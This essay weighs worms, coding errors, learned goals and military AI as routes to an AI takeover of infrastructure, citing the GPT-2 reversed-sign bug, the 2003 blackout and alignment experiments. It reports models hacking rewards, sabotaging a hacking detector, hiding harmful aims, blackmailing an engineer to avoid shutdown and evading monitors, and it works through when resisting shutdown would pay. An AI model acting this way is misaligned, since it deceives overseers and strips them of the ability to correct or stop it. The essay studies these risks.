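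The first reply is that a program that can break into a computer can usually do more than copy itself. Computer experts told Hoy and colleagues that a slightly altered Morris worm could have erased files, or secretly changed information for weeks before anyone noticed. Far more depends on computers now than in 1988, when the Morris worm spread. Guan and colleagues list water systems, energy, health care and transport among the services that networked computers support. In 2017, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya disrupted hospitals and shipping.

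Computers are also infrastructure, so if a data centre's owners could not remove the copies for months, the copies would have taken over the data centre without gaining access to a power station. This is probably the best answer to the objection, because it only requires the copies to persist.

However, the copies would have to work together towards a goal to run a power grid. The claim that a worm needs neither great intelligence nor hostile aims to cause damage is convincing, but the claim that it needs neither to gain control is much less so. A worm that spreads indiscriminately may be very hard to remove and still do nothing with the machines it infects.

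Even people who take self-replicating AI seriously do not assume that most copies would seek power. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario on the AI Alignment Forum, has the first such systems appear in mid-2026 and grow to about 100,000 copies by November. Real progress has been slower, as Anthropic still described AI worms as "months away" in October 2026. In the story, 70% of the copies exist to make money, 20% to wage cyberwarfare and 3% to cause destruction, while the rest have miscellaneous goals. But a copy that only makes money still needs a computer, so owners would have to remove the harmless copies as well as the destructive ones to get all their machines back.

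## The view that a programming error is the greatest danger

The Morris worm overloaded computers mainly because its author misjudged one number. People who see programming errors as the greatest danger expect more accidents of this kind, with worse consequences. Every large program contains errors that nobody has found, because testers can try only a small fraction of the conditions it will run under.

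This view concerns programming errors that give a program the wrong job without making it less capable. They are rare, since most errors make a program worse at its job. In an AI system, the most obvious place for such an error is the code that calculates the reward. The more capable the model, the more effectively it would pursue the wrong result. Hackers reversed a sign on purpose in Yampolskiy's example of the cancer-curing system, and OpenAI reversed one by accident four years after he published it.

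### OpenAI's reversed sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write what people wanted. One task was to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Paid workers read each passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. The team used about 5,000 of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which continuation people would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scored highly.

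The reward model's score was not enough by itself. In a trial that rewarded only an automatic measure of cheerfulness, GPT-2 produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The team therefore subtracted a penalty when the model drifted too far from its original way of writing. The full training score was:

R = r − b × log(p/q)

- *R* is the total score, which training tries to raise.
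- *r* is the reward model's score for a continuation.
- *p* is the probability that the model in training will write that continuation.
- *q* is the probability that the original model would have written it.
- *b* is a number that sets the strength of the penalty.

If both models are equally likely to write a continuation, *p*/*q* is 1, its logarithm is 0, and there is no penalty. If the model in training favours text that the original would almost never write, *q* is tiny and the penalty is large. The original model had learned from ordinary prose, so the penalty kept the writing natural.

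Then, while reorganising the code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They explain that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty.

An invented example shows why the second reversal mattered. Suppose *b* is 0.1, and compare three models that each give only one reply, so that *p* is 1. The first is always polite, the second is always offensive, and the third always writes nonsense. The original model would have given the polite and offensive replies about once in 22,000 tries each, so for both, log(p/q) is about 10 and the penalty is about 1. The original model would almost never have written the nonsense, so suppose log(p/q) is 100 and the penalty is 10.

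| Reply | r | Penalty | Correct score (r − penalty) | Whole score reversed (−r + penalty) | Penalty reversed as well (−r − penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Offensive | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Nonsensical | 4 | 10 | −6 | 6 | −14 |

When the score is calculated correctly, the polite reply scores highest, even though the reward model gives the nonsense a slightly higher *r*. Reversing the whole score turns the penalty into a bonus for text the original model would never write, so the nonsense scores highest. Reversing the penalty a second time makes it a penalty again, but *r* stays reversed. The nonsense now scores lowest, and training favours the offensive reply, which is fluent and is what people liked least.

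OpenAI told the workers rating the text to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative. The reward model learned to score such text very low, so with the sign reversed, that text earned the highest reward. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it was continuing. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the assembly line, could have prevented this by letting the workers rating the text stop the training.

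The episode confirms this view's central claim that a small coding error can make a model act against its makers' wishes without reducing its ability. But GPT-2 could only write short pieces of text. It had no access to other systems and did nothing to prolong the training, and the team could discard the result.

### Could a reversed sign be catastrophic?

The bug started an argument on online forums about AI safety. One participant had assumed that the worst outcomes from advanced AI would require an extraordinary coincidence, and OpenAI's account cast doubt on this. A powerful system trained to do the opposite of what people value might be worse than an indifferent one.

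A sceptic replied that a reversed sign produces the worst outcome only if everything else works, because the system would need an accurate measure of human values before an error could reverse it. This is a good reason to doubt the very worst outcome but a weaker reason to doubt a takeover, since a system with an inaccurate measure might still seek power for some other purpose.

Another sceptic argued that developers would notice the error and switch the system off, because a system that starts out knowing nothing would behave badly long before it learned to deceive anyone. The sceptic had often reversed a sign by mistake, and the system had usually just failed to learn. They put the chance that such an error would kill everyone before anyone noticed at less than one in a million. Someone else replied that even one in a million was probably too high for something so bad. This participant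 thought the figure had concrete grounds, since the error had already happened once at a major company and extra care might make a repeat only about ten times less likely.

The claim about systems that start out knowing nothing doesn't fit current practice very well. GPT-2 could already write fluently when OpenAI began rewarding it, which is why the bug produced fluent text. Developers still begin reinforcement learning with a model that has learned a great deal. The second sceptic accepted that a reversed sign could be dangerous if developers gave a goal to a system that was already capable, but doubted that they would build AI that way.

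The argument that someone would notice is stronger. A model that did the opposite of what its users asked would fail even simple tests, and developers now watch training more closely. Anthropic checks training episodes with automatic monitors. It tested an important part of this monitoring on realistic examples of reward hacking, and the monitors caught about 90% of the examples often enough that the company would have treated them as severe problems. An error that leaves a model's behaviour looking normal is much harder to catch.

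### Anthropic's exposed reasoning

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed an error of this kind in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company had decided against a general release largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws.

In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task, the code that calculated the reward mistakenly had access to the model's chain of thought. Anthropic generally tries to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. If training punishes a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it down, and anyone who reads its reasoning loses a warning. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of STEM problems.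 The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how the model reasons. It considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down. In one test, models had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models had almost never managed this while writing out long chains of thought, but Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic does not say that the error caused the increase.

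Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, criticises Anthropic's handling of the error in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). It counts the error as at least the second independent accident of its kind at Anthropic. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after that, and estimates that a few hours' work could have revealed the larger error.

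Redwood Research suggests, for instance, that someone could have inspected 100 random samples of what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance of finding none in 100 samples would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the earlier error, because it was much rarer. Redwood Research thinks that even this rarer error may have affected the model's behaviour because it came so late in training.

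One reader of this criticism replied that the exposed reasoning probably did not affect the reward. On an office task, the reward code only needs to check whether the model did the work, so it might have received the chain of thought and ignored it. Others answered that a model acting as judge could easily mark down a stated intention to cheat, even if its main job was to check the result. Anthropic's disclosure partly supports this answer, because in some cases the reasoning did reach preference models, which score a model's output by how much people would like it. The reader's point may still hold for episodes where a simple program checked the answer.

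Redwood Research accepts that Anthropic did not rely heavily on the chain of thought in its safety case, and praises the company for reporting the error. It thinks the main result for now is less reason to trust the chain of thought of models that are not very dangerous anyway. It expects such errors to become more likely and more serious as companies hand more of AI development to AI systems, which may overlook faults that nobody trained them to look for.

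The error gave Mythos Preview no new access and, as far as is known, no harmful goal. It may only have made a harmful goal harder to detect if something else had produced one. Such a loss of warning would matter a great deal in a takeover, and a similar one contributed to one of the largest power failures in history.

### The 2003 blackout

FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, ran its network with a control-room system made by GE Energy. The software had about four million lines of code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). One part raised an alarm whenever a power line or other equipment needed attention, because no operator could watch every reading at once.

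This part contained a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the exact timing of two processes. Under rare conditions, and for only a few milliseconds, both could write to the same data at once. This had never caused a problem in more than three million hours of operation, but on 14 August 2003 it corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the sequence of events:

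- **14:14.** The last valid alarm arrived. The system went on collecting accurate data, but it had no way to warn the operators that the alarms had stopped.
- **14:32.** A neighbouring company phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy had received no alarm for it, and an operator dismissed the report.
- **14:41.** The main server running the alarm program failed. A backup took over, but the frozen program moved across with everything else, and the backup failed at 14:54.
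- **15:05.** A high-voltage line touched an overgrown tree and shut off, although it was carrying only 44% of the power it could safely carry.
- **15:08.** Technicians restarted the main server. Their checks showed every program running, so they assumed that they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked, and the alarms were still frozen.
- **15:32 and 15:41.** Two more lines shut off after touching trees, at 88% and 93% of their emergency limits. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines.
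- **15:42.** An operator told the technicians that the alarms were not working. They decided against a full restart, which would have left the operators with even less information during an emergency.

At 16:05:57 another overloaded line disconnected, which BTW Media identifies as the direct trigger of the wider collapse. Most of the collapse took place between 16:10 and 16:13, too fast for people to control. The blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. Some places had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

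Engineers took about eight weeks to find the bug. They had to slow the software down to reproduce the failure. A GE Energy manager told The Register that he was not sure more testing would have revealed it, and Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute agreed that some faults escape any amount of testing. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, disagreed. He blamed makers of critical systems for ignoring a large body of research on how to write reliable software.

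Kropp nevertheless thought power companies should worry more about intruders than about faulty software. Joe Weiss, a security consultant, agreed and pointed out that failures like this one are very rare. So even people who believed bugs were unavoidable did not consider them the greatest danger.

The bug was also only one of several causes. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the industry's reliability council, NERC, blames decisions by people and organisations rather than events such as "the alarm processor failed". If FirstEnergy had cut back its trees, those three lines would not have failed in this way, whether or not the alarms worked. But if the operators had known that anything was wrong, they could have used the nearly two hours between the last alarm and the final trigger to reduce the load on the network.

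### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have accidents like this. He called such accidents "normal", meaning inevitable rather than frequent, and one *Book Review* of his work quotes him as saying, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." *Beyond Normal Accidents* traces his theory to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant.

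According to PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), Perrow identified two features that make a system prone to these accidents. The first is complexity, meaning no single operator can immediately foresee the results of an action. The second is tight coupling, meaning a process is hard to pause once it begins. The encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents* explains that these accidents require both, because people can often repair an unexpected combination of failures if they have enough time. It gives the example of two faults that together start a fire and silence the fire alarm.

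Adding safeguards may not help. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that safeguards can create new kinds of accident by making a system more complex. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. FirstEnergy's backup server is a milder example, since the fault carried over to it when it took over the work.

The blackout fits Perrow's theory only in part. The last few minutes were tightly coupled, but the operators had plenty of time before that, and both official investigations concluded that people could have prevented it. However, Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable applies to many systems over many years, so one preventable accident does not refute it.

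The system in which OpenAI reversed the sign had both of Perrow's features. It collected human choices, updated the reward model and trained GPT-2 at the same time, and a bug in any of these tasks could break the whole process. Ziegler and colleagues planned to work in batches in future. They would collect a set of choices and finish the reward model before using it to train the language model. This would loosen the coupling and give people more time to find mistakes, so developers could limit how far errors spread even if errors are inevitable.

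### Crashes and takeovers

The main objection is that bugs cause crashes rather than takeovers. Perrow's theory gives a reason to expect accidents, but no reason to think a malfunctioning system will seize control of anything. FirstEnergy's alarm program, for example, got stuck in a loop. It stayed frozen after a restart only because the technicians had used the wrong kind, and it had no aim that staying frozen would serve.

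This objection works well against ordinary software, but less well against an AI agent, which already works towards goals and can find its way around obstacles. A bug in an alarm program would have to create this ability by chance, whereas a bug in an agent only has to change the goal or remove a limit on what the agent can reach, as happened when Anthropic ran tests that were wrongly connected to the real internet. Errors can also do harm by misleading people who trust a system. In 1979, for example, US computers falsely reported a missile attack.

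The reversed sign is the best counterexample to the objection, but such an error is unusual. Reversing the whole score would normally have ruined GPT-2's writing, and only the second reversal prevented this. As the objection predicts, most errors in training code probably make the model learn badly or not at all, and someone then fixes the code.

Smaller errors in the reward may be more dangerous because the damage they do is less obvious. Anthropic checks the tasks it uses for training and found numerous faults in those for Mythos Preview, including some that could have rewarded cheating. It fixed these but missed others. Early versions of the model sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, seemed to cover up what they had done. Anthropic thinks this happened mainly because training had unintended effects in new situations, but that faulty tasks may also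 have contributed.

However, those versions were still trying to do what their users had asked. An error that completely reverses a model's aims is easy to notice, and errors that escape notice usually leave most of the model's behaviour as the developers intended. To lead to a takeover, an error would have to seem harmless during testing and have drastic effects later. The 2003 bug stayed hidden for millions of hours before it caused trouble, but then it only stopped a program from working. Nobody has documented an error that both stayed hidden like that one and redirected a capable system like the one at OpenAI.

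How much weight this view deserves depends on how common such errors are. Suppose a company's training code contains 1,000 undiscovered errors, each with a one-in-a-million chance of redirecting a model without anyone noticing. The chance that at least one does so is about 0.1%. If each error had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the total would be about 63%. A figure of 1,000 errors is plausible for a large program, but nobody has measured the chance that a given error would redirect a model. Even a redirected model would have to rely on the abilities and access it already had to survive a shutdown or keep control of a power grid.

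## The view that learned goals are the greatest danger

Training can give a model aims that nobody chose, even if the code has no errors, and nobody can yet reliably read those aims from the finished weights. People who consider this the greatest danger think that careful developers with good intentions could cause a takeover by training a capable model in the usual way.

### From a score to an aim

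The argument starts with a reward that only approximates what the developers want. Many developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method the researcher Paul Christiano helped invent. A high rating means that someone liked an answer, but the answer may still be false or useless.

Next, the model learns some tendency that fits the reward. Suppose a company trains an agent to keep servers running and scores it by how long a monitoring screen shows no faults. If the agent can clear a fault only by repairing a server, an agent that aims to keep the servers working earns the same score as one that aims to keep the screen clear, so training doesn't favor the aim the company intended. Once the company lets the agent edit the monitoring software, the two aims can lead to different behavior, because the agent can then clear the screen without repairing a server.

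A better scoring rule would fix this example, but it would not have helped the agent that went to the coin's old spot, because its designers had scored the right thing. Its training episodes varied too little. If one episode in a million would reveal the difference between two aims, training for 100,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of never including such an episode (0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.90). A company that then ran the model 100 million times would encounter about 100 of them.

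More variety may not be enough if the model understands that it is in training. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, an essay by the researcher Ajeya Cotra published on Cold Takes, describes a hypothetical, very capable model called Alex that knows how its developers train it. While people are in control, Alex gets the most reward by always appearing safe, whatever it would do if they were not. Its good behaviour would then be poor evidence of its aims, since a trustworthy model would behave the same way.

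### Why control would help with almost any aim

An unintended aim need not involve power. For example, a model might care too much about clean monitoring screens. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a harmless-sounding aim could be dangerous in a sufficiently advanced system. His example was a chess-playing robot. It can't win games once someone has switched it off, and more computing power would help it play better, so without careful design it would resist being turned off, break into other machines and copy itself.

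In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is a means to something else, and Bostrom argued that a few such goals, including survival and acquiring resources, would serve almost any final goal. He also argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, so a system would not come to share human values just by becoming smarter. Infrastructure matters because electricity and data centres are resources for nearly every purpose, and because whoever controls them can switch an AI system off.

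Whether a system has reason to resist shutdown depends on how likely resistance is to work. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of achieving its aim if it keeps running and a 10% chance if it accepts a shutdown, because someone else may finish the job. If it resists and fails, it has no chance. Resisting is then the better choice only if it succeeds more than about 11% of the time (0.1 ÷ 0.9). A more capable system would therefore resist a shutdown that a weak one with the same aim would accept. If this is right, years of good behaviour from weaker models would give little reassurance about stronger ones.

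The argument does not hold for every aim. A system that aimed to obey its operators would gain nothing by resisting them, and neither would one whose aim ended with the day's task. "Almost any aim" therefore means almost any open-ended aim that takes no account of what people want. Omohundro and Bostrom do not show that training produces such aims.

In *The loss of control of AI*, a talk at the University of Maryland, Cohen (2026) argues that reinforcement learning that trains agents to maximise long-term reward gives them an incentive to secure complete control of the reward, if they can confidently do so, which would mean blocking human control. As remedies, Cohen discusses making agents pessimistic, so that they avoid actions with uncertain results, training them to imitate people, and making them myopic, so that only immediate reward counts. All of these seem to make a system less capable,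 so a company that adopted them when its rivals did not might fall behind. Cohen therefore expects that countries will have to coordinate.

### Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies grow AI systems rather than design them, and that training a system to behave a certain way does not make it want what its trainers wanted. For instance, natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food and gave them a taste for sweetness, which many now satisfy with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have similarly unpredictable preferences, which a world without people would best satisfy. They conclude that if anyone builds one with anything like current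 methods, everyone will die, and they call for a worldwide halt.

The comparison with evolution is suggestive but inexact. Developers can test a half-trained model, inspect it and train it again, whereas natural selection had no plan and no means of examining the organisms it produced. Yudkowsky doubts that this will be enough. In a debate in August 2026, he said he expected aligning a superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions (*Transcript*, gustaf, 2026). His opponent, Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at the UK AI Security Institute, signalled strong disagreement.

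Christiano is also alarmed, but less pessimistic. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined an AI takeover as one in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. Such a takeover would be far larger than an AI system controlling one data centre for months.

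He argues, according to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, that training rewards models for high scores instead of teaching them to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He cited a test in which a Claude agent used a fake user to pressure a person who stood in its way. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lectures, added that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

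Christiano also discussed remedies in a podcast that month, speaking as a private citizen, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that better graders and repairs to faulty rewards will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. Combining several approaches might improve the odds. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working and failed independently, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.6³). But they may well fail together, since a model capable enough to defeat one could probably defeat the others. Christiano hopes that AI systems will themselves find a solution while they are still improving.

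### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

The argument so far is mostly theoretical. Two experiments from 2025 tested whether training a model on one kind of bad behaviour would also produce other kinds.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about violence, politics or AI.

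The team then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o almost never did. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the end of humanity.

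*Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that training comparison models on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training them on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. The change therefore depended on what the code implied about the assistant. In the harmful examples, it implied that the assistant was knowingly or carelessly putting a user at risk.

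Researchers disagree about what the model learned. One explanation, reviewed in *Follow the Gradient*, is that a general tendency to misbehave fits the examples better and is more stable than a tendency to misbehave only when writing code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that training on insecure code erodes the model's existing alignment. If so, the model lost some of its restraint but did not gain a new aim, and the experiment would be weaker evidence for learned goals.

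The 20% figure also depends on how researchers measure it. Domingues and colleagues point out that most studies use about fifty questions at most, and some fewer than ten, and that the rate changes with the questions, the judge and the thresholds. They built a test of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and hostility to humans. They fine-tuned each of eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, then tested them without the items from the same subject area as the training. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers.

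The comparison models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so the effect was real. But models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. Domingues and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice makes them give harmful recommendations. A takeover would depend much more on the first tendency than on the second, and the overall rate does not distinguish between them.

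### Cheating on coding tasks

Betley and colleagues chose examples of bad behaviour for the model to copy. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether something similar could happen in a company's ordinary training. They took a model that had not yet had safety training and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they knew a model could cheat on them.

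The model learned to pass the tests without solving the problems. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways it had never been rewarded for. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained private reasoning about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly answer.

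Ordinary safety training on chat conversations only partly corrected this. The model then behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested it only by chatting could have missed the problem.

Three other measures worked better. Preventing the model from cheating prevented the wider misbehaviour, and safety training on more varied situations reduced it. The third was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. This resembles the result for insecure code written for teaching. Learning to break a rule seems to lead to wider misbehaviour mainly when the model has reason to treat breaking that rule as wrong.

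The experiment comes closer to real development than the one on insecure code, because the tasks and the training method were Anthropic's own. But the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and selected tasks where cheating would earn a reward, so the experiment doesn't show what happens by default. They did show that one plausible fault in training can produce deception and sabotage without anyone rewarding either.

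### Goals or habits?

Sceptics question whether reward produces goals at all. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that training a model with reward need not make reward its goal. Reward changes the weights so that whatever the model just did becomes more likely. The result may be a large collection of habits, none of which refers to reward or to anything else in the distant future. Cohen's argument describes what an ideal reward maximiser would have an incentive to do, and a model made of habits might never act on that incentive.

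This is a serious difficulty for the theory, but habits can be dangerous too. An agent that has learned to work around obstacles on thousands of long tasks may treat a person who wants to stop it as another obstacle, and it could do some harm without having a lasting goal. Still, that habit would normally stop when the task did, and a system would have to keep acting long after any single task would have ended to control infrastructure for months.

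The experiments also show erratic conduct, as disturbed habits would produce. A model that gives misaligned answers 20% of the time still gives acceptable ones the rest of the time. If an agent acted on a harmful aim in a fifth of its steps, and each step were independent, it would complete ten harmful steps in a row about once in ten million attempts. Real steps are not independent, because an agent builds on what it has already done, so it may persist in a bad course. But neither experiment tested whether a model would pursue one harmful aim over weeks. The misalignment was also not hidden. Some answers openly praised dictators, and Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure code study, called the outputs "very obviously unethical" in BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen*.

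In the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, the reward directly reinforced cheating, and the model cheated almost every time, but it attempted sabotage only 12% of the time. Consistent power-seeking might therefore require tasks on which gaining power directly raises the score. For example, an agent that runs a business or defends a network often does better with more money, computing power or access. Training may already have encouraged something like power-seeking in Alibaba's ROME agent, which began mining cryptocurrency during training.

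### How far alignment training carries over

If bad behaviour can spread from a narrow set of examples, good behaviour might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). In tests with fictional scenarios, earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, which looks much like the self-preservation that Omohundro predicted.

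Kutasov and colleagues think Claude misbehaved because it had learned little about how to behave as an agent, rather than because the reward had taught it to protect itself. Most of its safety training had consisted of chat conversations. They think that in an unfamiliar situation it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which included science fiction about dangerous AI. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a character.

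The team then compared several kinds of further training. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
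| A larger set of those examples | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as the larger set of test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the user has to make the difficult choice and the AI only discusses it. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit. When the team left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's principles for it, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AI cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make the model harmless.

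These results count against the idea that training produces aims developers cannot influence. But Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations much like the tests could improve the test results without improving separate audits, so a developer could easily mistake a narrow fix for a general one. They worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. The misbehaviour in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study started on such tasks.

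In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he considered most current language models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future models. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a more sober account of Anthropic's experience, reporting that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' success, since some training does carry over widely. But developers cannot yet count on that, so they have to check what each model has learned.

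Checking a model's aims by reading its reasoning is becoming harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. A harmful aim that a model had learned might never appear in anything it writes, so his team is working on tools that examine a model's internal activity directly.

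## The view that military training is the greatest danger

AI companies mostly try to train their models not to deceive people, break into computers or resist being stopped, but armed forces want systems that can use these skills against an enemy. People who see military training as the greatest danger think that a mistake about who the enemy is, or whether a war has begun, would be enough for such a system to use them against its own side.

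Armed forces also give their systems access that other builders would have to steal. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, list five jobs that an advanced military AI would probably do: plan strategy, command units such as drones and ships, run early warning and nuclear retaliation, develop weapons, and attack enemy computers, including those that run infrastructure. They argue that a failure in any of these jobs could cause a global catastrophe even if the AI never improved itself. For example, a planning system might advise striking first, and a system that commands every unit could send them all the same wrong order. Turchin and Denkenberger think that armed drones, which get most of the public attention, may be the safest part of military AI.

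Competition makes careful checking risky, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. A guest interviewed by the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes swarms of drones that would react and coordinate faster than people can, over self-repairing communications networks. These features would also make a faulty swarm hard to stop. Yampolskiy pointed out in 2015 that military robots had no technical need for a person's approval before killing, so armed forces could drop the requirement at any time.

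### Why an army and a power-seeking AI would want the same things

Turchin and Denkenberger start from Omohundro's argument that survival and resources help with almost any aim. They add that an AI with an open-ended aim needs ways to defeat its rivals, which include owners who might switch it off, governments, other developers and other AI systems. Even a benevolent AI would need them to protect people from other AIs. Armies also keep adopting AI because it helps them win, so the AI's need for weapons and the army's need for AI both lead to armed AI systems.

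They also expect military projects to develop fastest. An AI that rebels early has to escape from its owners while improving itself, and each task interferes with the other. An AI whose owners help it avoids this problem, and the owners most eager to help would be those who want power over rivals. Such an AI could cooperate with its owners until they had won together, then turn on them.

The argument depends on rivals reaching advanced AI at nearly the same time, since a developer with a long lead might not have to fight anyone. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random times within a year, the first two would be about eight hours apart. They concede that most AI teams are not trying to build general intelligence. So far, companies rather than armies have built the most capable models, although Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that a government might seize civilian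 research once its military value became clear.

A larger gap in the argument is that a system can have the capabilities to take control without the aim of doing so. An army can train a system to break into networks without making it want to keep control of them. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that a system better at violence than negotiation will probably come to prefer violence. The experiments in which narrow harmful training had broad effects make this more plausible, but none of them involved training for war.

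### An exercise mistaken for an attack

Armed forces practise with simulated attacks that look as real as possible, and a simulation can enter a live system by mistake. This happened on 9 November 1979 at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missiles aimed at the United States and Canada. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, test data showing a missile attack entered the live side of NORAD's computer system for three minutes. NORAD took eight minutes from when the data appeared to conclude with confidence that no attack was under way.

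Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, who heard the story from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski told him that William Odom, his military assistant, had woken him at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* adds that Brzezinski was about to call the president when he learned that the alarm was false. The Soviet leadership later complained to Washington.

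Accounts of the cause differ. The National Security Archive attributes the alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer system, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes it to a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. Odom (1979) forwarded the defence secretary's explanation to Brzezinski on 21 November, in *NORAD False Alarm*, so that the president could read it, "if only for the record".

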